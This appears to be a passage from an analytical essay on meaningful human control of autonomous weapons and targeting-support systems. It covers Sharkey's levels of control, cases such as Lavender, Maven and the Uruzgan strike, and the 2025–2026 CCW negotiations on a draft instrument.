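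Decision-support systems raise the opposite problem. The software does not fire weapons, and a person could in principle spend all day reviewing one recommendation. Kahn and colleagues describe two systems, Gospel and Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza to generate targeting recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. The American equivalent, the Maven Smart System, combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets.

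All three systems could operate at level 2 or level 3, depending on how they are used, and the public descriptions do not settle which arrangement their users have followed. Each can produce many targets at once, which fits level 2 if a person chooses among them. But if commanders intend to attack every entry that passes a check, reviewers only approve or reject one name or building at a time, which is level 3 repeated hundreds of times.

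The main dispute about Lavender is over how long operators had to decide on each target it generated. Early reporting said they had only seconds, but Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect. Relying on 2024 reporting by Dwoskin, they write that Israel's use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept under their rules of engagement.

This correction matters because a few seconds per person would fail Sharkey's fourth condition, time to deliberate. But it doesn't show that the condition was met. A confidence level is a policy about a whole class of targets. If, for illustration, a commander accepted recommendations that were right nine times out of ten, a list of 1,000 people would contain about 100 mistakes, and the confidence level wouldn't show which ones they were. Somebody would still need time to look at each case to find them.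 Kahn and colleagues leave the wider controversy aside, and their brief correction doesn't give a figure for how long reviewers spent.

According to Kahn and colleagues, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short period.

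If twenty people handle as many targets as two thousand did, there is about a hundredth as much staff time for each target. Much of the lost time was presumably spent gathering and passing along information, which software can do without any loss of judgement. Faster preparation could leave a commander more time to think. But if the military uses the time saved to strike more targets, each target could get less deliberation than before, even though a human still approves every one. The reports of Maven's use against Iran describe how fast information reached commanders, but not how long they then considered it.

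### When nobody has a program's advice

Mistakes would still happen without the software. CNA found that misidentification, in which forces attack civilians they mistake for military targets, caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case from May 2011, soldiers at a mountain outpost that had been attacked every day for a week saw four figures digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. One seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. The commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four. They had been cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles. The case closely resembles Sharkey's hypothetical example of an observer who mistakes muckrakes for rifles.

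Those soldiers feared an imminent attack, so Sharkey could reply that they had no real chance to deliberate. That reply is harder to make about an attack in Uruzgan province in February 2010. A Predator drone watched two vehicles, later joined by a third, for about three and a half hours. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped for the occupants to pray, and moved away until they were about 12 kilometres from American forces. Helicopters then fired on them, causing 23 civilian casualties.

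The people who decided on the attack in Uruzgan had enough time, but they never learned that children were present. Analysts studying the drone's video had reported the children, but they could communicate only through the drone's crew, whose descriptions to the ground force were often more aggressive than the analysts' own. The decision-makers therefore lacked the full awareness of the target area that Sharkey's first condition requires. The attack stopped when the helicopter pilots noticed brightly coloured clothing, typical of Afghan women, on people running from the vehicles. Sharkey's second and fifth conditions are meant to make this sort of intervention possible, but in Uruzgan it came far too late.

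CNA concludes that the search for human control should not concentrate on the moment when someone pulls the trigger. From 2009, international forces in Afghanistan did more at the planning stage. They studied normal civilian life in an area and placed snipers in advance so that they would need less artillery and bombing. Civilian casualties from their operations fell, with no apparent harm to the mission. These changes are compatible with Sharkey's conditions because they gave people better information and fewer decisions to make in a hurry. But they weaken any suggestion that a final human decision is enough by itself.

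Heller argues more broadly that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls his emotions, when real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased. Like Sharkey, he starts from the distinction between fast and slow thinking. He says that people make almost 95% of their decisions by fast thinking, and that the share is probably higher in combat. Sharkey concludes that weapons should give people time to think slowly, but Heller concludes that war will rarely allow it. He therefore favours certifying weapons in advance, as Cummings does.

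The 95% figure comes from a medical journal and covers decisions in general, so it is weak evidence of how a targeting officer works on one building over an afternoon. Heller's more relevant evidence comes from simulations of the work that automated air defence supports. In one, naval air-defence officers assessed approaching aircraft in six 18-minute scenarios. They gave too much weight to information that supported their conclusions, and experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. In another, Patriot operators made different errors depending on whether misleading information about an aircraft arrived early or late.

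Sharkey had earlier suggested better ethical training and closer monitoring of soldiers. Heller replies that training people out of their biases has mostly failed. He probably overstates this for automation bias, since Skitka's students followed fewer wrong instructions after learning about it. But Sharkey's stronger reply doesn't depend on training. His five conditions are requirements an attack must meet before a person's approval counts as control, not a description of how soldiers normally think. Evidence that people judge badly when they are rushed, exhausted or poorly informed is therefore a reason to insist on those conditions.

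This reply works well for planned strikes, where commanders can usually wait, but much less well for a patrol under fire or a ship with a missile coming towards it, where waiting may be fatal. It could also make level 1 impossible to criticise. If every human error shows that the person wasn't really deliberating, no error could count against deliberation. Uruzgan is a useful case because the missing condition can be identified independently of the outcome. The children were in the analysts' reports, but the people deciding did not know about them.

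Neither CNA's figure nor Heller's catalogue of biases shows that a machine would have done better. CNA attributes half of the casualties to misidentification, but this isn't an error rate, because it leaves out the times when soldiers looked at a suspicious person and correctly held their fire. Accident inquiries have the same gap. They examine the Patriot crews who fired on friendly aircraft, but an operator who rejected a false alarm is unlikely to have prompted an inquiry. CNA recommends that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit people they were not meant to hit. A fair comparison would also have to match the missions, because a weapon that fires only at incoming shells will look safer than a patrol in a village, whether a person or a machine makes the decisions.

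## How states and scholars have used and disputed the scale

Most documented users of Sharkey's scale are scholars, and several belong to ICRAC, the campaigning body he helped to found. Sharkey included the levels in guidelines he wrote for the April 2018 session of the UN's Group of Governmental Experts, which has held the CCW's formal talks on autonomous weapons since 2017. A month later, he and four colleagues turned the levels into a proposal for German law. In 2019, Amoroso and Tamburrini built a set of draft treaty rules around them in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*. Bode and Watts used the levels in 2021 to describe air defence systems.

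Governments' support for human control is much wider, but it doesn't amount to support for the scale. In August 2018 the Group adopted a principle that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of lethal force must be retained". Amoroso and Tamburrini also quote official positions from the UN Security Council's five permanent members. Russia did not doubt that humans must keep control of the machine, Britain promised that its weapons would always be under human control, and China found the phrase "meaningful human control" too general. None of the quoted positions mentions Sharkey's scale, and a government could agree with all of them and still operate weapons at level 4.

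### Different rules for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini keep Sharkey's five levels but reject the idea that one level of control should apply to every weapon. They think a uniform rule would probably be either too loose for a drone hunting targets in a town or too strict for a gun that shoots down rockets. They start instead from three purposes of human control, which are to stop a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians, to keep somebody legally answerable for what the weapon does, and to ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives.

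They then propose "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and the weapon's capabilities, and the "then" part sets the level of control. Levels 1 and 2 are the default, and states may allow less human control only under exceptions they have agreed internationally.

| Circumstances | Control required |
|---|---|
| No agreed exception | Level 1 or 2 |
| Planners chose the target in advance, know that it exists and have mapped it with reasonable certainty | Level 3 may be enough |
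| A setting such as the high seas or a desert, where a human confirms that no civilians are present | Level 3 may be enough |
| A purely defensive weapon protecting an occupied site or vehicle | Level 4 may be enough |
| The weapon can loiter, swarm or make decisions it has learned | A strong reason to require level 1 or 2 |
| Level 5 | Incompatible with meaningful human control |

Amoroso and Tamburrini reword two of the levels. Sharkey's level 4 gives the human "restricted time to veto", while in their version a human supervises the program and can override it or abort the attack. Their definition has no time limit, so it also covers slower systems. Sharkey's objection to haste does not apply to those systems, but his objection that doubt results in an attack still does. At level 5, their program attacks "without further human involvement", based on goals that people set when they planned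 or activated the mission. The word "further" implies that people are always involved at some point, even with a fully autonomous weapon.

Their level 1 also returns to the wording of February 2014, in which a human "engages with and selects" targets, without the word "deliberates". They deal with the quality of the human's thinking separately, through training and design. They say operators should learn how the weapon is likely to fail and how to resist automation bias. They also say the weapon should present its data in a form people can understand and explain why it proposes an action. These requirements would help an operator deliberate, but they omit Sharkey's fourth condition, enough time to do so.

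It can be hard to assign a level to fire-and-forget missiles, which home in on a target by themselves after launch. A missile that locks onto a tank the operator has picked is at level 1. Some missiles can also be fired in a salvo and coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. Amoroso and Tamburrini place the salvo at level 1 if the operator ordered the destruction of one specific line of tanks, even though each missile seems to choose its own target, as at level 5. They would not make the same exception when the operator only marks out a "kill box" and the missile searches it and picks the target, as the British Brimstone can. They note that in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version of Brimstone that let a human select the target by laser, because the autonomous version was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan.

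The exception for targets chosen in advance is the most doubtful. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that humans have already made the decision in planning, so the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. But this assumes that the planners were right. In the Belgrade embassy bombing, the planners had chosen the wrong building, and an operator checking for changes would have found none. The exception for deserts and the open sea has a similar weakness, since it relies on a human to confirm that no civilians are present, which American forces in Uruzgan got wrong.

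### Missile defence under each rule

Suppose a rocket is heading for a barracks, and a gun in automatic mode will fire at it in about six seconds unless a supervisor stops the gun. This is level 4, which Sharkey's guidelines of April 2018 forbid. Requiring a human to approve the shot would be level 3, which they also forbid, and six seconds is too short for anyone to deliberate over a list of targets. Applied literally, the guidelines leave the people in the barracks without this defence.

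Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow the gun to fire if a treaty included an exception for such weapons. They give the American Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and the German MANTIS as examples. They accept that some defensive tasks may be too fast for a human to follow, and suggest that the display might use colours to show how closely an incoming object resembles a known projectile. Sharkey and his co-authors had reached much the same result with their defensive exception of May 2018.

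The two exceptions give different results for a long-range missile battery with airliners flying nearby. Sharkey and his co-authors limited theirs to systems that can hardly fire at anything but munitions, so a battery that can also engage aircraft does not qualify. Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception depends on whether the weapon is purely defensive and what it protects, so the battery would seem to qualify. They want rules to depend partly on whether civilians and friendly forces are present, which could close this gap, but their exception for defensive weapons does not mention this condition. The narrower wording isn't a complete answer either, because the Patriot system that shot down the Tornado had classified it as a munition.

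Amoroso and Tamburrini's approach therefore handles the ordinary case better than the April 2018 guidelines do, but it requires a longer negotiation because each exception needs a definition that states can agree on and others can check. They suggest that states declare which weapons they place under an exception and why. They also take up a proposal by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann that states keep records of each engagement and hand them to a treaty organisation when there is good evidence of a violation.

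### Control before the attack

The Dutch government has favoured a "wider loop", in which commanders exercise meaningful human control when they plan an attack. Two of its advisory bodies set out the idea in 2015. On this view, a weapon at Sharkey's level 5 could still be under human control, because people chose the objective, area and conditions beforehand. Cummings's proposal to certify targets and weapons in advance uses similar reasoning.

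Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that planning can provide some control over a target known in advance, but they think it does little for targets that appear during a mission. A weapon that circles for a long time in search of targets is the hardest case, because the conditions that justified launching it may no longer hold when it attacks. A state also has a duty to take care to spare civilians throughout an operation, and it cannot act on that duty if none of its people can influence what the weapon does. The ICRC likewise told the Group in 2019 that control in the wider loop did not adequately capture what humanitarian law requires.

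Merel Ekelhof, who studies military targeting, and the philosopher Steven Umbrello have raised a related objection to the scale. They argue that the debate concentrates on the last step between a human and a weapon and neglects the rest of the targeting process. Before anyone approves a strike, other people have usually set its purpose, gathered intelligence, estimated the harm to civilians and chosen the munition. Umbrello also argues that if planning and design count as forms of control, even "full" autonomy need not be a problem.

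The levels describe one operator and one program, so they have no obvious place for an attack in which a pilot bombs coordinates that a whole staff has deliberated about and the pilot has not. But planners cannot know what will have changed by the time a weapon arrives, which is why Sharkey wants somebody to be able to notice. Good planning should mean fewer bad proposals at the last step before an attack, though a check is still needed there. Estonia and Finland called the final interaction before a weapon delivers force "the most critical point", and Brazil argued that most of the obligations in humanitarian law concern the use of a weapon, particularly the decision to engage.

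The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", from its 2012 directive. It told the Group in 2018 that "there is not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level" for every context. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite and accept this remark, but they want states to agree on strict defaults and list the exceptions. The American phrase, by contrast, sets no minimum and leaves open who decides what is appropriate.

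Sharkey's levels are only a rough guide to how much judgement an operator exercises, which gives the American position some support. A standard based directly on the operator's time and information would be closer to Sharkey's five conditions than the levels are, but the American term "appropriate" doesn't require anyone to consider either.

### The Group's draft text

In 2023 the CCW's member states asked the Group to formulate elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The Group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, drafted a "rolling text" that delegates revised from session to session. Its central phrase became "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that delegates were still debating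 the phrase's meaning in September 2025, when 42 states declared the text ready to serve as a basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number of supporting states at more than 70.

Pakistan offered the Group a distinction between judgement and control in September 2025. Judgement meant answering legal questions, such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Control meant being able to act on the answers by starting or stopping an attack, or by changing its method or target. Sharkey's third and fourth conditions require judgement, and his fifth requires control.

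The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its draft of 18 December, stated that human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. It then listed measures that states "should" take. These measures overlap only partly with Sharkey's conditions.

| Sharkey's condition | Closest provision in the December 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Full awareness of the target area when starting a specific attack | The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, partly through limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements |
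| Ability to notice and react to changes since planning | The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, but nobody has to watch the target area |
| An active mental part in the attack | A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command |
| Enough time to deliberate | None |
| A means of suspending or aborting the attack quickly | People can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself |

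The "and/or" in the last row means that a weapon with a self-destruct timer might comply even if nobody could call it back. Under a separate clause, states should prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". This is the closest the draft came to the psychology Sharkey drew on, but it named no measure for doing so and again used "should". In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the Group's March session, Stop Killer Robots wanted the requirements in that part of the text to become legally binding.

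The larger difference is that the draft text covers only systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. This describes level 5 and seems to include level 4, where the supervisor may never intervene. It excludes software that lists or proposes targets for people to approve, so it does not address how long an officer should spend on a recommendation from a system like Maven or Lavender. The Group considered the conditions under which states may use weapons that Sharkey would mostly prohibit because they do not leave a human in control.

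In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC proposed to narrow those conditions by banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It reasoned that a civilian bus may carry soldiers in the morning and be an ordinary bus again by the time a weapon strikes it, while a warship is much less likely to change in this way. Such a rule would make the operator's awareness of recent changes less critical but still necessary. Earlier versions of the Group's text included the restriction to objects that are military by nature, but the July 2026 draft did not.

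### The decisions of 2026

The Group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Robert in den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result", according to the automatic transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria told the same meeting that the outcome was well below its expectations because a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

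Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats revised the text intensively in the final 15 hours. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (한겨레21, 2026), an article in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21, compares the final report with the June draft. The final report dropped the limit on the number of engagements, the rule against a weapon changing its own mission parameters, and the ban on using these weapons where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as humanitarian law requires.

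States had argued over the substance of some of the deleted text. Israel told the Group that the law requires an attacker to reasonably assess expected harm from the information available, not to foresee everything a weapon will do. The United States said that the ban on unforeseeable effects duplicated another clause. Austria answered that the ban had long been in the text without objection and only restated existing law.

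Delegates also disagreed over whether a weapon must be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Russia, India and Israel said that some of these terms were unclear, although a representative of the University of Nottingham supplied definitions. Turkey argued that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. According to Hankyoreh 21, none of the four terms appears in the final report. Their removal matters for Sharkey's first condition because an operator who cannot tell what a weapon is likely to do is only partly aware of the situation, even with a good view of the target area.

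The central phrase also changed from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", so "human" now describes only the judgement. States including Portugal and Pakistan wanted the earlier order because they worried that a machine could exercise the control. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the report still requires control and human judgement and specifies how people exercise them. He also said it includes a broad range of measures to reduce risk, but his summary did not mention automation bias.

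Whether a human must control the weapon directly also remained in dispute. Shortly before the report's adoption, Turkey said for the record that it did not read the text as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, according to a UN transcript. Sharkey doesn't require constant control either, but he requires a person to deliberate about each attack. Turkey's reading does not rule out weapons that attack without such deliberation.

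In den Bosch's explanation of the report's description of autonomous weapons, given in the same session, comes close to Amoroso and Tamburrini's distinction between a line of tanks and a kill box. If personnel have identified a particular formation themselves, it counts as a "specific group of targets". If they specify only a class of targets and the system finds members of it, the system remains an autonomous weapon. He added that the description depends on a system's capabilities, not its purpose. A gun with a lethal automatic mode therefore seems to count as an autonomous weapon even while its crew approves every shot, whereas on Sharkey's scale the same gun changes level with its mode.

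In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, Aurel Sari warns that it may be impossible to say in advance which combination of parts is the weapon. The report describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". In a military network, one sensor may find a target, a separate program may confirm it and a distant launcher may fire, and these parts can change from one attack to the next. Sharkey's levels face the same problem because they assume a program and a human with clear roles.

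The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), had judged it a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty despite what it had lost. Russia saw no need for new law. It had told the preparatory meeting that human control was important but that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" themselves.

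Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports how the wording changed on the conference's last night. Earlier in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the CCW decides by consensus, so one state can block a decision. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposed wording was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the text contained neither. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Until they produce binding rules, each state can decide for itself, within existing humanitarian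 law, how much time and information its operators need.
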